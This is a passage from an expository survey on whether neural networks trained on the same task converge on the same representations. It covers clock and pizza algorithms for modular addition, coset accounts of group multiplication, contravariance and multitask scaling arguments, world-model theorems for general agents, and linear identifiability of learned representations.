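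Their proposed method uses what mathematicians call a *group representation*, which has nothing to do with a network's activity. It assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each member $a$ of the group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. On the dial, $\rho(7)$ is a rotation by 210 degrees and $\rho(8)$ a rotation by 240 degrees, and their product is a rotation by 90 degrees, which is $\rho(3)$. The method has three steps:

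1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the correct answer.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by multiplying this by the matrix that undoes $c$ and adding up the diagonal entries of the result: $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$.

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel. For rotations, the score equals $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the clock score, so the clock is a special case. A group usually has several basic group representations from which one can build all the others. In modular addition, the basic ones correspond to the frequencies.

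Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on seven groups, using four random starts for each. They concluded that every network used this method but that the choice of group representations varied. Among 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects and differing only in their starting weights, most used two representations, but some used more, and the selection differed between runs. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than the simpler networks, even though they had more adjustable weights.

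Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the simplest group representations, which would have made the outcome predictable, but this was only a loose tendency. Networks often learned representations with larger matrices than they needed. When two representations had matrices of the same size, networks more often learned the one that performs worse for a given total size of weights. The researchers took this as evidence for weak rather than strong universality. It seemed that the task limited which parts a network could learn, and that chance partly determined which of those it did learn.

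### A second reading of the same networks

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion about the learned algorithm.

To tell whether two rearrangements, done in turn, move an object from place 1 to place 5, you only need to know the place where the first one puts that object and the place whose object the second one moves to place 5. If these are the same place, the answer is yes. Of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, 24 move an object from place 1 to place 5, and these 24 form a *coset*. There are 25 such questions, one for each starting place and destination, and their answers together identify the combined rearrangement.

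A single unit can partly test whether the two intermediate places match. The first input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the intermediate place, and the second contributes the opposite number for the same place, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. Because the unit replaces negative totals with zero, it also outputs zero for some pairs that don't match, and the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect those. The networks also used other cosets, including the division of rearrangements into even and odd.

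Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it perfect, as expected if the contributions have to cancel. The loss fell when each unit output the absolute value of its total instead of discarding negative totals. The coset account explains this improvement, because each unit can then detect mismatches in both directions, but the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect it.

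Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices of one group representation almost exactly from a network's activity. The mathematics partly explains how each team could find support for its account. The answers to the 25 questions, written in a five-by-five grid with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form the matrix of a group representation. A change of axes turns this matrix into the ones that Chughtai and colleagues recovered. The two accounts can therefore agree about what the network has computed by that point and still disagree about how the network computed it. Stander and colleagues also showed that the scores in step 3 rise and fall with the number of cosets that contain both the candidate and the right answer, so one can't tell from a good fit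 to the formula which procedure the network used.

The choice of account affects which networks count as alike. Stander and colleagues found circuits that used cosets of the same subgroup but aligned with different group representations in different runs. These circuits are different under the matrix account but do the same thing under the coset account. Some of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues counted against strong universality may therefore come from how they described the networks.

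### Clock or pizza

Zhong and colleagues returned to modular addition, with $n=59$, and compared two transformers that differed only in their *attention*, the part that sets how much each input contributes to the next layer. In one network, attention was constant, so the network added the vectors for the two numbers. In the other, attention was learned and depended on the inputs, which lets a network multiply. They concluded that the network with constant attention used the pizza method and the one with learned attention used the clock.

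Two measures distinguished the clock method from the pizza method. *Gradient symmetry* compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input's vector. It is 1 if both inputs have the same effect, as in the pizza method, and generally lower for the clock. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the score for the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as it does in the pizza method. The researchers also discarded all but the three most important circles of each network's input vectors.

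| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs. The pizza method has this weakness when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. An intact network compensates by using several circles, because inputs that are opposite on one usually aren't on another. The pizza formula also accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores for a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

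Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. At low strengths, most of the networks they classified resembled pizzas, and above a fairly sharp threshold, most resembled clocks. The threshold was higher for wider networks. The task was the same throughout and the networks solved it perfectly, so on this reading the architecture determined the algorithm and the constancy half of the test failed. Some networks near the threshold may have combined the two methods, with one circle working as a clock and another as a pizza.

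These results cover only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues classified a network only if its input vectors formed clear circles, which was true of 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In the other networks, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of the analysis of these for later.

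### An approximate remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives a way to find a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factors.

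The dial can illustrate this, since 12 = 3 × 4. The sum of 7 and 8 leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 3, which allows 3, 6, 9 and 12. It leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4, which allows 3, 7 and 11. Only 3 is on both lists. A network can do the same with waves. A wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours and one of frequency 3 every four hours, so a network can add two waves that peak at the allowed answers:

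$$
\cos\big(120^\circ(c-3)\big)+\cos\big(90^\circ(c-3)\big).
$$

The right answer scores 2, and the next-highest answers, 6 and 12, score 1. On a single ordinary dial, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.87.

A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, but waves still work approximately. With $n=59$ and frequency 10, six steps come to 60 places, one more than a full turn. The wave is therefore highest at 0, almost as high at 6 and 53 (0.99), and slightly lower at 12 and 47 (0.98). It picks out roughly the multiples of six, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. In their account, a network uses several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer, and the right answer is the one consistent with all of them.

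They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose the network picks $m$ different frequencies at random and adds their waves. The right answer then beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$
m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.
$$

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin above a tenth of the highest possible score ($\rho=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$) when $n=59$, and eight are enough when $n=5{,}900$. The number needed is $O(\log n)$, meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention over a wide range of $n$, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

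One exception is a network with a single hidden layer that receives each number as its own on-off input, without a learned vector. It uses about $n/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $n=59$, whereas earlier studies of networks with learned vectors found only a handful. Adding a second layer or learned vectors sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

### The same disc in both types

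In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that the supposed clock networks are close to pizza networks. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied the cloud of points that each group's activity formed across all pairs of inputs.

They start from the finding that each of these units, before it discards negative values, computes approximately the sum of one wave for each input. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the inputs' angles and the unit shifts both waves by the same amount $\varphi$, then

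$$
\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi .
$$

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Every unit in the group is a mixture of these two numbers, so the cloud is a flat disc, as the pizza method requires. The clock method would instead put every point on a circle. If the units shift the two waves by unrelated amounts, they mix four numbers, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

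The researchers downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and pizza networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the group the researchers examined, and the points formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. These results are good evidence against the claim that the learned-attention networks complete the clock's multiplication before the first layer of units.

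The results are less conclusive about whether the two types use the same algorithm throughout. The theorem can't rule out the clock on its own, because it assumes that each unit adds one wave for each input, which excludes the clock's multiplication. The case against the clock therefore also depends on how well this assumption fits trained networks. It fits well, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer units in the learned-attention networks also contain a wave that depends on $a+b$. They think attention acts as a weak form of multiplication there.

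The measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced also still separate the two types on average, although individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a standard distance between distributions, which is zero for identical ones:

| Property compared | Constant and learned attention | Constant attention and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input pairs at which units respond most | 0.03 | 0.20 |
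| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.23 |

The two transformers are close in the first and third rows, but their distance in gradient symmetry is more than half that of the pair in the last column. Both transformers are also far from a network that simply adds its input vectors by the older measures, though all three have the disc. One possible explanation is that gradient symmetry depends on the whole network, while the disc describes only the first layer. Directions with less than 1 per cent of the variation may also affect later layers, much as the small components that Ding and colleagues deleted from BERT carried useful information.

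The network with concatenated inputs differs more clearly. It receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, and its first layer forms a torus. With more than one layer, it reaches the final circle by the second layer, while the others often pass through another disc. The architecture therefore still affects the representation, even if the type of attention matters less than Zhong and colleagues thought.

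Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that the disc is a flattened torus, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc. They suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. But once a network has placed each number on a circle, every pair of inputs is already a point on a torus, and the next layer's weighted sums project that torus linearly. The suggestion rules out a clock that multiplies before the first layer, but otherwise it mostly follows from placing the numbers on circles.

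### When abstraction guarantees the answer

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their position to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures without changing the method. The comparison is fair, but one can take it too far, since a description as general as "add modulo $n$" fits every network that adds correctly.

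A shared description is a discovery only if a network could have solved the task without fitting it. Some of the descriptions in this literature don't meet this condition. Any function of a number modulo $n$ can be written as a sum of waves, so writing a network's activity this way reveals nothing about the network. McCracken and colleagues also prove that first-layer units respond only on approximate cosets, but acknowledge that any wave-like unit would satisfy the theorem. Their definition sets almost no limit on the size of an approximate coset, and the frequency-10 wave in the example above is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the units follow waves.

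Other claims could have failed:

| Claim | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| Each first-layer unit follows essentially one frequency | Units that mix many frequencies |
| Pure waves can replace these units | A loss of accuracy after the replacement |
| The number of frequencies grows with $\log n$ | Growth in proportion to $n$ |
| Networks favour frequencies that share a factor with $n$ | No such preference when $n=66$ |

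McCracken and colleagues found support for all four, with some exceptions. A memorized table would fail the first, and the single-layer networks without learned vectors fail the third. Narrow networks have more units with a secondary frequency, and in transformers, layers after the first also contain waves that depend on $a+b$. The fourth result is particularly useful because it connects the networks with the remainder theorem. If the networks were just using convenient waves, there would be less reason to expect them to favor waves that match exact remainders.

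The researchers first expected networks to use exact remainders when $n$ had factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that fit this expectation, alongside others that didn't, and the two kinds of unit looked and behaved alike, so the researchers adopted this broader description to cover both. Broadening a hypothesis after seeing the results is risky, as it was with the description of the task in the contrast test. It is easier to defend here because the broader version predicted numerically how the number of frequencies grows, and the counts agreed.

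The more detailed descriptions make predictions that the abstract one can't. When a network is reduced to one circle, the pizza account predicts which pairs of inputs it will get wrong, but the remainder account doesn't. Treating clocks and pizzas as the same algorithm works for predicting how many frequencies a network will use for $n=1{,}000$, but not for predicting how it will fail when damaged, at least for the networks that Zhong and colleagues tested.

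McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at Marr's computational level, which is more abstract than the word "algorithm" suggests. Because Stander and colleagues found cosets in networks that combine rearrangements, McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, though they haven't tested the many groups between addition and rearrangement. If the conjecture is right, the general strategy stays the same when the task changes from addition to rearrangement, so the contrast half of the test fails at this level unless we treat all group operations as one task. The particular cosets do change with the group, as contrast requires, but constancy is only partial at that level of detail, because networks trained on the same group with different starting weights still end up with different cosets.

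## Arguments that demanding tasks leave few solutions

Modular addition may allow several methods because it is an easy task. Recognizing thousands of kinds of objects or predicting arbitrary text is much harder, and some researchers argue that few networks can do these tasks well. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence (constraint, capacity and simplicity), but only constraint depends mainly on the task.

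### Constraint, capacity and simplicity

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that, for a network of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions. They called this the *contravariance principle*. The *multitask scaling hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues applies the same idea to networks that learn many tasks at once. The argument goes like this:

1. A network that does several tasks well must meet the requirements of all of them.
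2. Each new task or training example excludes some networks that met the earlier requirements.
3. So fewer networks can do many tasks well than can do a few.
4. So two networks that do many tasks well are likely to resemble each other.

If $S(A)$ is the set of networks that solve task $A$, then $S(A\text{ and }B)=S(A)\cap S(B)$, which can't be larger than $S(A)$. The argument therefore holds through step 3, provided that the new tasks exclude some networks. Step 4 is a further claim about how the remaining networks are arranged.

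Huh and colleagues add that common training objectives already combine many tasks. A language model has to predict the next token whatever the text is about, and a model that fills in hidden patches of photographs has to solve a different problem for each choice of patches.

The *capacity hypothesis* holds that larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. If a training objective has one best representation, small networks may be unable to produce it, and two of them may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and therefore to each other. Whether a network reaches the optimum set by the objective and data depends on its size and training. But the argument assumes a single optimum, or several similar ones, which is a large part of what we want to know. If there are many different optima, extra capacity just makes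 more of them reachable.

A larger network can also fit the same examples in more ways, which works against the constraint argument. Huh and colleagues answer with the *simplicity bias hypothesis*, that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. If many solutions fit but training favours the simplest, large networks should still converge. The bias may come from an explicit penalty, such as one on large weights, or from the training process itself.

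In this case the task only determines which solutions are available, and the learner selects among them. For example, the modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues trained got beyond memorization only under a penalty on large weights or some similar pressure. Learners with different biases might converge on different solutions to the same task.

### Fewer solutions can be further apart

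A numerical example shows why step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose a solution is a number $x$ and the only requirement is $x^2\le 1$. Every number from −1 to 1 qualifies, and two picked at random differ by 2/3 on average. Adding the requirement $x^2\ge 1$ leaves only −1 and 1, and two random picks then differ by 1 on average. There are now two solutions instead of infinitely many, but they are less alike on average because the new requirement excluded everything in between.

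*Recurrent* networks process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activity back in at each step. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that these networks, too, found qualitatively different solutions under identical training settings, though these fell into only a handful of classes. Some differences appeared in the networks' activity on familiar inputs, and others only when the inputs went beyond the training range.

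Even a smaller set of solutions may be enormous. Each output that a network must produce exactly gives one equation for its weights to satisfy, and typically removes one dimension from the set of solutions. A network with a billion weights and a million required outputs could still vary along about 999 million dimensions. Much of this variation might not affect the representation, but we can't tell how much by counting the required outputs.

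A task may also constrain some parts of a solution more than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that produce four rhythms, named after the brain's theta, alpha, beta and gamma rhythms. The units that produced the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the rest in most training runs, while the relations among the units for the other three rhythms varied. The researchers think this probably reflects differences in what the task requires of each rhythm. If so, whether a task determines the solution has to be asked separately for each part of the solution.

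### Recurrent networks on harder and harder tasks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle directly. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts for each condition. They stopped training each network once its error reached a threshold set for the task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

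One task, the flip-flop, tested memory. The network occasionally receives +1 or −1 on each of several channels and must keep reporting the last value received on each. With three channels, it must be able to store any of $2^3=8$ combinations. The other tasks were comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

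The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels or, for position tracking, a third dimension. They also lengthened the delay between the pulses, and in another version required the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign.

They measured activity and weights separately. For activity, they fitted each network with a matrix $A$ that predicts its next state from recent ones, and then compared the matrices of two networks after the best rotation $C$:

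$$d(A_x,A_y)=\min_{C}\|A_x-CA_yC^{-1}\|_F .$$

This distance describes how activity changes over time, or the network's *dynamics*. To compare weights, the researchers measured the distance between the two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. They also doubled the length of the trials (or, in the pulse task, the delay) and recorded how much the networks' errors varied.

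| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Stronger feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Wider network | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Fell | Fell | Fell |

*Feature learning* is how much training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The researchers could strengthen it with a single setting, which they held constant when they varied the network's width.

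The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics but contradicts it for weights. Huang and colleagues found that weights move further from their random starting points on harder tasks, and they suggest that good solutions to these tasks lie further apart in weight space. In Marr's terms, harder tasks seem to allow fewer algorithms but more ways to implement them.

The other rows show that the task is only part of the explanation. Widening the networks or adding a penalty made them more alike even though the task stayed the same. Strengthening feature learning also had the same effects on dynamics and weights as making the task harder, and harder tasks produced stronger feature learning. Some of the effect of difficulty may therefore come from how it changes learning, as well as from the solutions it excludes.

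The result for dynamics doesn't hold for the representational similarity that alignment scores usually measure. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks with SVCCA, which ignores the order of events in time, similarity did not change uniformly with difficulty or with any of the other three factors. They argue that dynamics are the better comparison because recurrent networks compute through changes in activity. This is reasonable for recurrent networks, but the experiment still gives little support to the claim that harder tasks produce more similar representations.

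The dynamics were also still far from identical. On average, the distance between two networks was about ten times the distance between two samples of activity from the same network. Adding channels mostly gives a network more copies of one task, whereas the multitask scaling hypothesis is about adding different tasks. The version of the pulse task with a second question is closer to adding a different task, and it too made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike.

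### When two minimal networks must match

Cao and Yamins did not formally define "hard" and "few". *Contravariance Theory* gives a mathematical version of their argument. It calls two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other, and *strongly aligned* if each unit in one also has its own counterpart in the other, up to a change of scale. In the earlier example of four properties, networks A and B are only weakly aligned, because B's units mix the properties that A keeps separate.

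The difference matters once the networks apply their nonlinear rule. If every unit replaces negative values with zero, A's first unit has a bend where $s_1=0$, while B's first unit has one where $s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4=0$. A linear map can't move a bend, so the two layers no longer match after this step. If two networks are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, and the next layer uses the bends, their units must already have matched.

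The theorem states this as a minimum share of matching units:

$$\text{share of units matched}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the layer's width and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose bends the task forces the layer to use. If a task needs at least 60 of a layer's 100 units in this sense, at least 60 per cent of them have counterparts. The number $m$ serves as the measure of difficulty.

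This result still assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. A second theorem assumes it only at the last layer compared and derives the match at earlier layers, working backwards one layer at a time. It requires the networks to be *minimal*, which means roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant. It may also not hold for special combinations of weights, but the probability of choosing one at random is zero.

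*Contravariance Theory* concludes that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. This conclusion depends mostly on the solutions being minimal. A hard task doesn't by itself remove spare units from a large network, so something in the learner has to remove them. The paper leaves open whether real networks and brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the exceptional weights.

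Evidence suggests that language models may not be close to this ideal. In a transformer, the theory predicts unit-by-unit matches within the blocks that contain the neurons, though not in the running total that passes between blocks. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1 to 4 per cent of neurons were universal in models that differed only in their random initial weights.

Some image classifiers fit the theory better. According to *Contravariance Theory*, Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers trained from different random starts were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinear step, much less so just after it, and close again at the next layer. One would expect this if the nonlinear step separates networks whose units don't quite match and the next layer's weighted sums discard most of the difference.

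### A kernel that any modality would give

The arguments so far are about whether networks converge, not which representation they would converge on. Huh and colleagues derive that representation for a family of *contrastive* learners in an idealized world. The world is a series of discrete events, and a sensor gives each kind of event a distinct observation. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time (a positive pair) or were drawn independently (a negative pair).

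Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of $a$ and $b$, let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall frequencies, and let $q$ be the share of positive pairs in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a given pair is positive are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{negative}\mid a,b)}
=\log\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}
=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b)}+\underbrace{\log\frac{q}{1-q}}_{c}.$$

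The term $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is the *pointwise mutual information* of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than independent events would, and negative if they do so less often. The learner gives each observation a vector $f(a)$ and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors. The usual error measure is lowest when the score equals the log odds, so a learner that reaches the optimum has

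$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b)+c .$$

Its table of similarities is then the table of pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant.

Take a world with only two events, sun and rain, where the weather usually persists from one moment to the next:

| | Sun next | Rain next |
|---|---|---|
| **Sun now** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Rain now** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Sun and rain each have a frequency of 0.5. With natural logarithms, a pair of matching events has a value of $\ln(0.4/0.25)=0.47$, and a pair of different events has a value of $\ln(0.1/0.25)=-0.92$.

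No two vectors have exactly these dot products, because a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, and two vectors with a squared length of 0.47 can't have a dot product below −0.47. Adding the constant solves this. With five positive pairs for every four negative ones, $c=\ln(5/4)=0.22$, which changes the values to 0.69 and −0.69. A single unit can produce these if its value is 0.83 for sun and −0.83 for rain. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists whenever the world is smooth enough in a sense they define.

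Suppose one learner sees photographs of the weather and another reads the words "sun" and "rain". The words only relabel the events, so the four probabilities stay the same and the kernel is again 0.47 for like pairs and −0.92 for unlike ones. The vectors may differ, since the second learner could give sun −0.83 and rain 0.83 and get the same dot products.

The equality fails if the text does not distinguish the two events. If every caption says "weather", the only possible pair has probability 1, and its value is $\ln\big(1/(1\times1)\big)=0$. The photographs still give values that differ by 1.39 between like and unlike pairs, and no constant can make those values identical. Short captions in real collections also merge events, though to a lesser degree. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument strictly holds only if observations correspond one-to-one with events.

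Both modalities must also record the same events equally often, but people choose what to photograph and write about, and they often leave out what seems too ordinary. If the text covers rain mostly when it follows sun, its kernel will differ from that of the photographs even though the words are perfectly clear.

In the derivation, the kernel depends mostly on the data. If we change the probabilities in the table to 0.3 and 0.2, the kernel values change to 0.18 and −0.22, although the learner's task is still to tell positive pairs from negative ones. The derivation also covers only the vectors that the learner uses to score pairs, not how earlier layers compute them. Many language models learn by predicting tokens rather than by contrasting pairs, but Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that such models also learn which things occur together.

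### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues checked the idea on real data by comparing colours in images and text. Abdou and colleagues had found in 2021 that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and that the resemblance grows as models get better at predicting text.

Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10 images and counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other. From these counts they computed each pair's pointwise mutual information, then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high values lay close together. They also put 20 colour words into simple sentences and took the vectors from two language models, one trained contrastively and the other trained to fill in missing words. The arrangement from images and the two from language models all roughly matched CIELAB,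 a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people.

The study shows that two very different sources of data can have similar statistics. It is weaker evidence about image networks, because the image arrangement was calculated directly from pixel counts rather than learned by a network. The researchers also rotated, scaled and, where necessary, flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB, and presented the match as plots. Colour may also be an especially favourable case. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and differ only slightly in shade, so similar colours probably occur together in almost any collection of photographs.

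### What a general agent must know

Proofs about agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals, also show what demanding tasks require. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that stay in one environment but can pursue many goals there.

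They assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, with fixed rules and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. The rules are the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal may consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or offer a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the rules, with an error of at most

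$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If the agent is perfect ($\delta=0$) and an outcome has a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when $n=51$ and at most 0.01 when $n=5{,}001$. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge.

The proof relies on offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. Before the agent pulls the lever 100 times, we ask it to commit to either "at most 30 openings" or "more than 30 openings". A competent agent picks the more likely one. If we repeat this with other thresholds, we can estimate how often the door opens from the threshold at which the agent switches.

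The result depends on the goals having several steps. For goals that end after a single action, Richens and colleagues construct an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. This is consistent with Huh and colleagues' concession that narrow systems may not converge.

The theorem also requires some competence at every goal in the set, which real agents may lack. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of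 their environment. It also weakens the generality requirement.

These theorems support a version of the constraint argument, because two sufficiently general agents in the same environment must both have the information needed to predict it. The theorems don't determine the format of that information. The calculation uses only the agents' choices, so two agents that always choose alike give the same model, even if one plans with a stored table of probabilities and the other has only learned which action suits each goal. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

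An agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing all the causal relationships in its environment. Suppose each state includes two variables, and one influences the other within the same time step. The transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ are usually consistent with either direction of influence, so the agent needs to know which variable affects the other only when the environment itself changes, as in the 2024 theorem.

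*Contravariance Theory* cites Aran Nayebi's stronger 2026 result that an invertible map must connect two minimal systems if both become nearly perfect at the same tasks. Such a map preserves every distinction either system makes, but it can rearrange the distances between inputs almost arbitrarily, so the systems could still get a low alignment score.

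## When equal behaviour does and does not imply equal representation

Nayebi's result allows two equally capable systems to represent inputs with very different distances between them. A tighter result holds for the last layer of many common networks. If two of these networks give exactly the same output probabilities, a linear map turns one's last-layer representation into the other's. The proof requires exact equality and covers only the last layer, so it does not rule out large internal differences between networks that behave alike.

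### Networks with identical outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered networks that choose among possible answers $y$ to an input $x$ with the formula

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the input in the last layer before the output, a list of $M$ numbers. For each answer $y$, the network has also learned a list of $M$ numbers, $g(y)$. The larger the dot product of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, the higher the probability the network assigns to $y$. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, whose answers are tokens.

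A model has the property of *identifiability* if all versions of it that produce the same outputs must also agree internally, up to some stated class of changes. Neural networks never have this property for their weights, because one can always reorder the units. Roeder and colleagues proved that networks of this form have it for their representations, up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

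1. Take two answers, such as "cat" and "dog", and divide one probability by the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $\big(g(\text{cat})-g(\text{dog})\big)\cdot f(x)$.
2. Two networks with the same probabilities have the same log ratio, so this dot product is equal in both.
3. Do this for $M$ pairs of answers, and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of a matrix, $L$ for one network and $L'$ for the other. Then $L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x)$.
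4. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x)=Af(x)$, where $A=(L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$ is the same for every input.

For example, let $M=2$, and suppose that both networks give a picture a log ratio of 2 for cat over dog and 5 for cat over ship. If the first network's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must represent the picture as (2, 5). If the second network's are (1, 1) and (0, 1), it must use (−3, 5). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first turns (2, 5) into (−3, 5), and the same rule converts the first network's representation of any picture into the second network's.

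Step 4 requires $M$ difference vectors that point in independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. A network therefore needs at least $M+1$ possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, because it has about 50,000 tokens and its representation has at most a few thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten labels and 512 units in its last layer has too few answers, so its outputs determine at most nine directions of the representation and leave the other 503 undetermined.

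The theorem requires both networks to assign the same probability to every possible answer on every input, including answers that are plainly wrong. This is much stricter than equal accuracy, but the networks can differ in architecture and training. The linear map between the two layers may stretch some directions, so layers with a perfect CCA score could still have a lower CKA score and different nearest neighbours. Roeder and colleagues report that trained networks came closer to linear equivalence as data, network capacity and the amount of training increased.

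### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether the result holds approximately when the outputs are close. They started with the usual measure of closeness, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)} .$$

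They proved that this divergence, averaged over inputs, can be as small as one likes while no linear map connects the representations.

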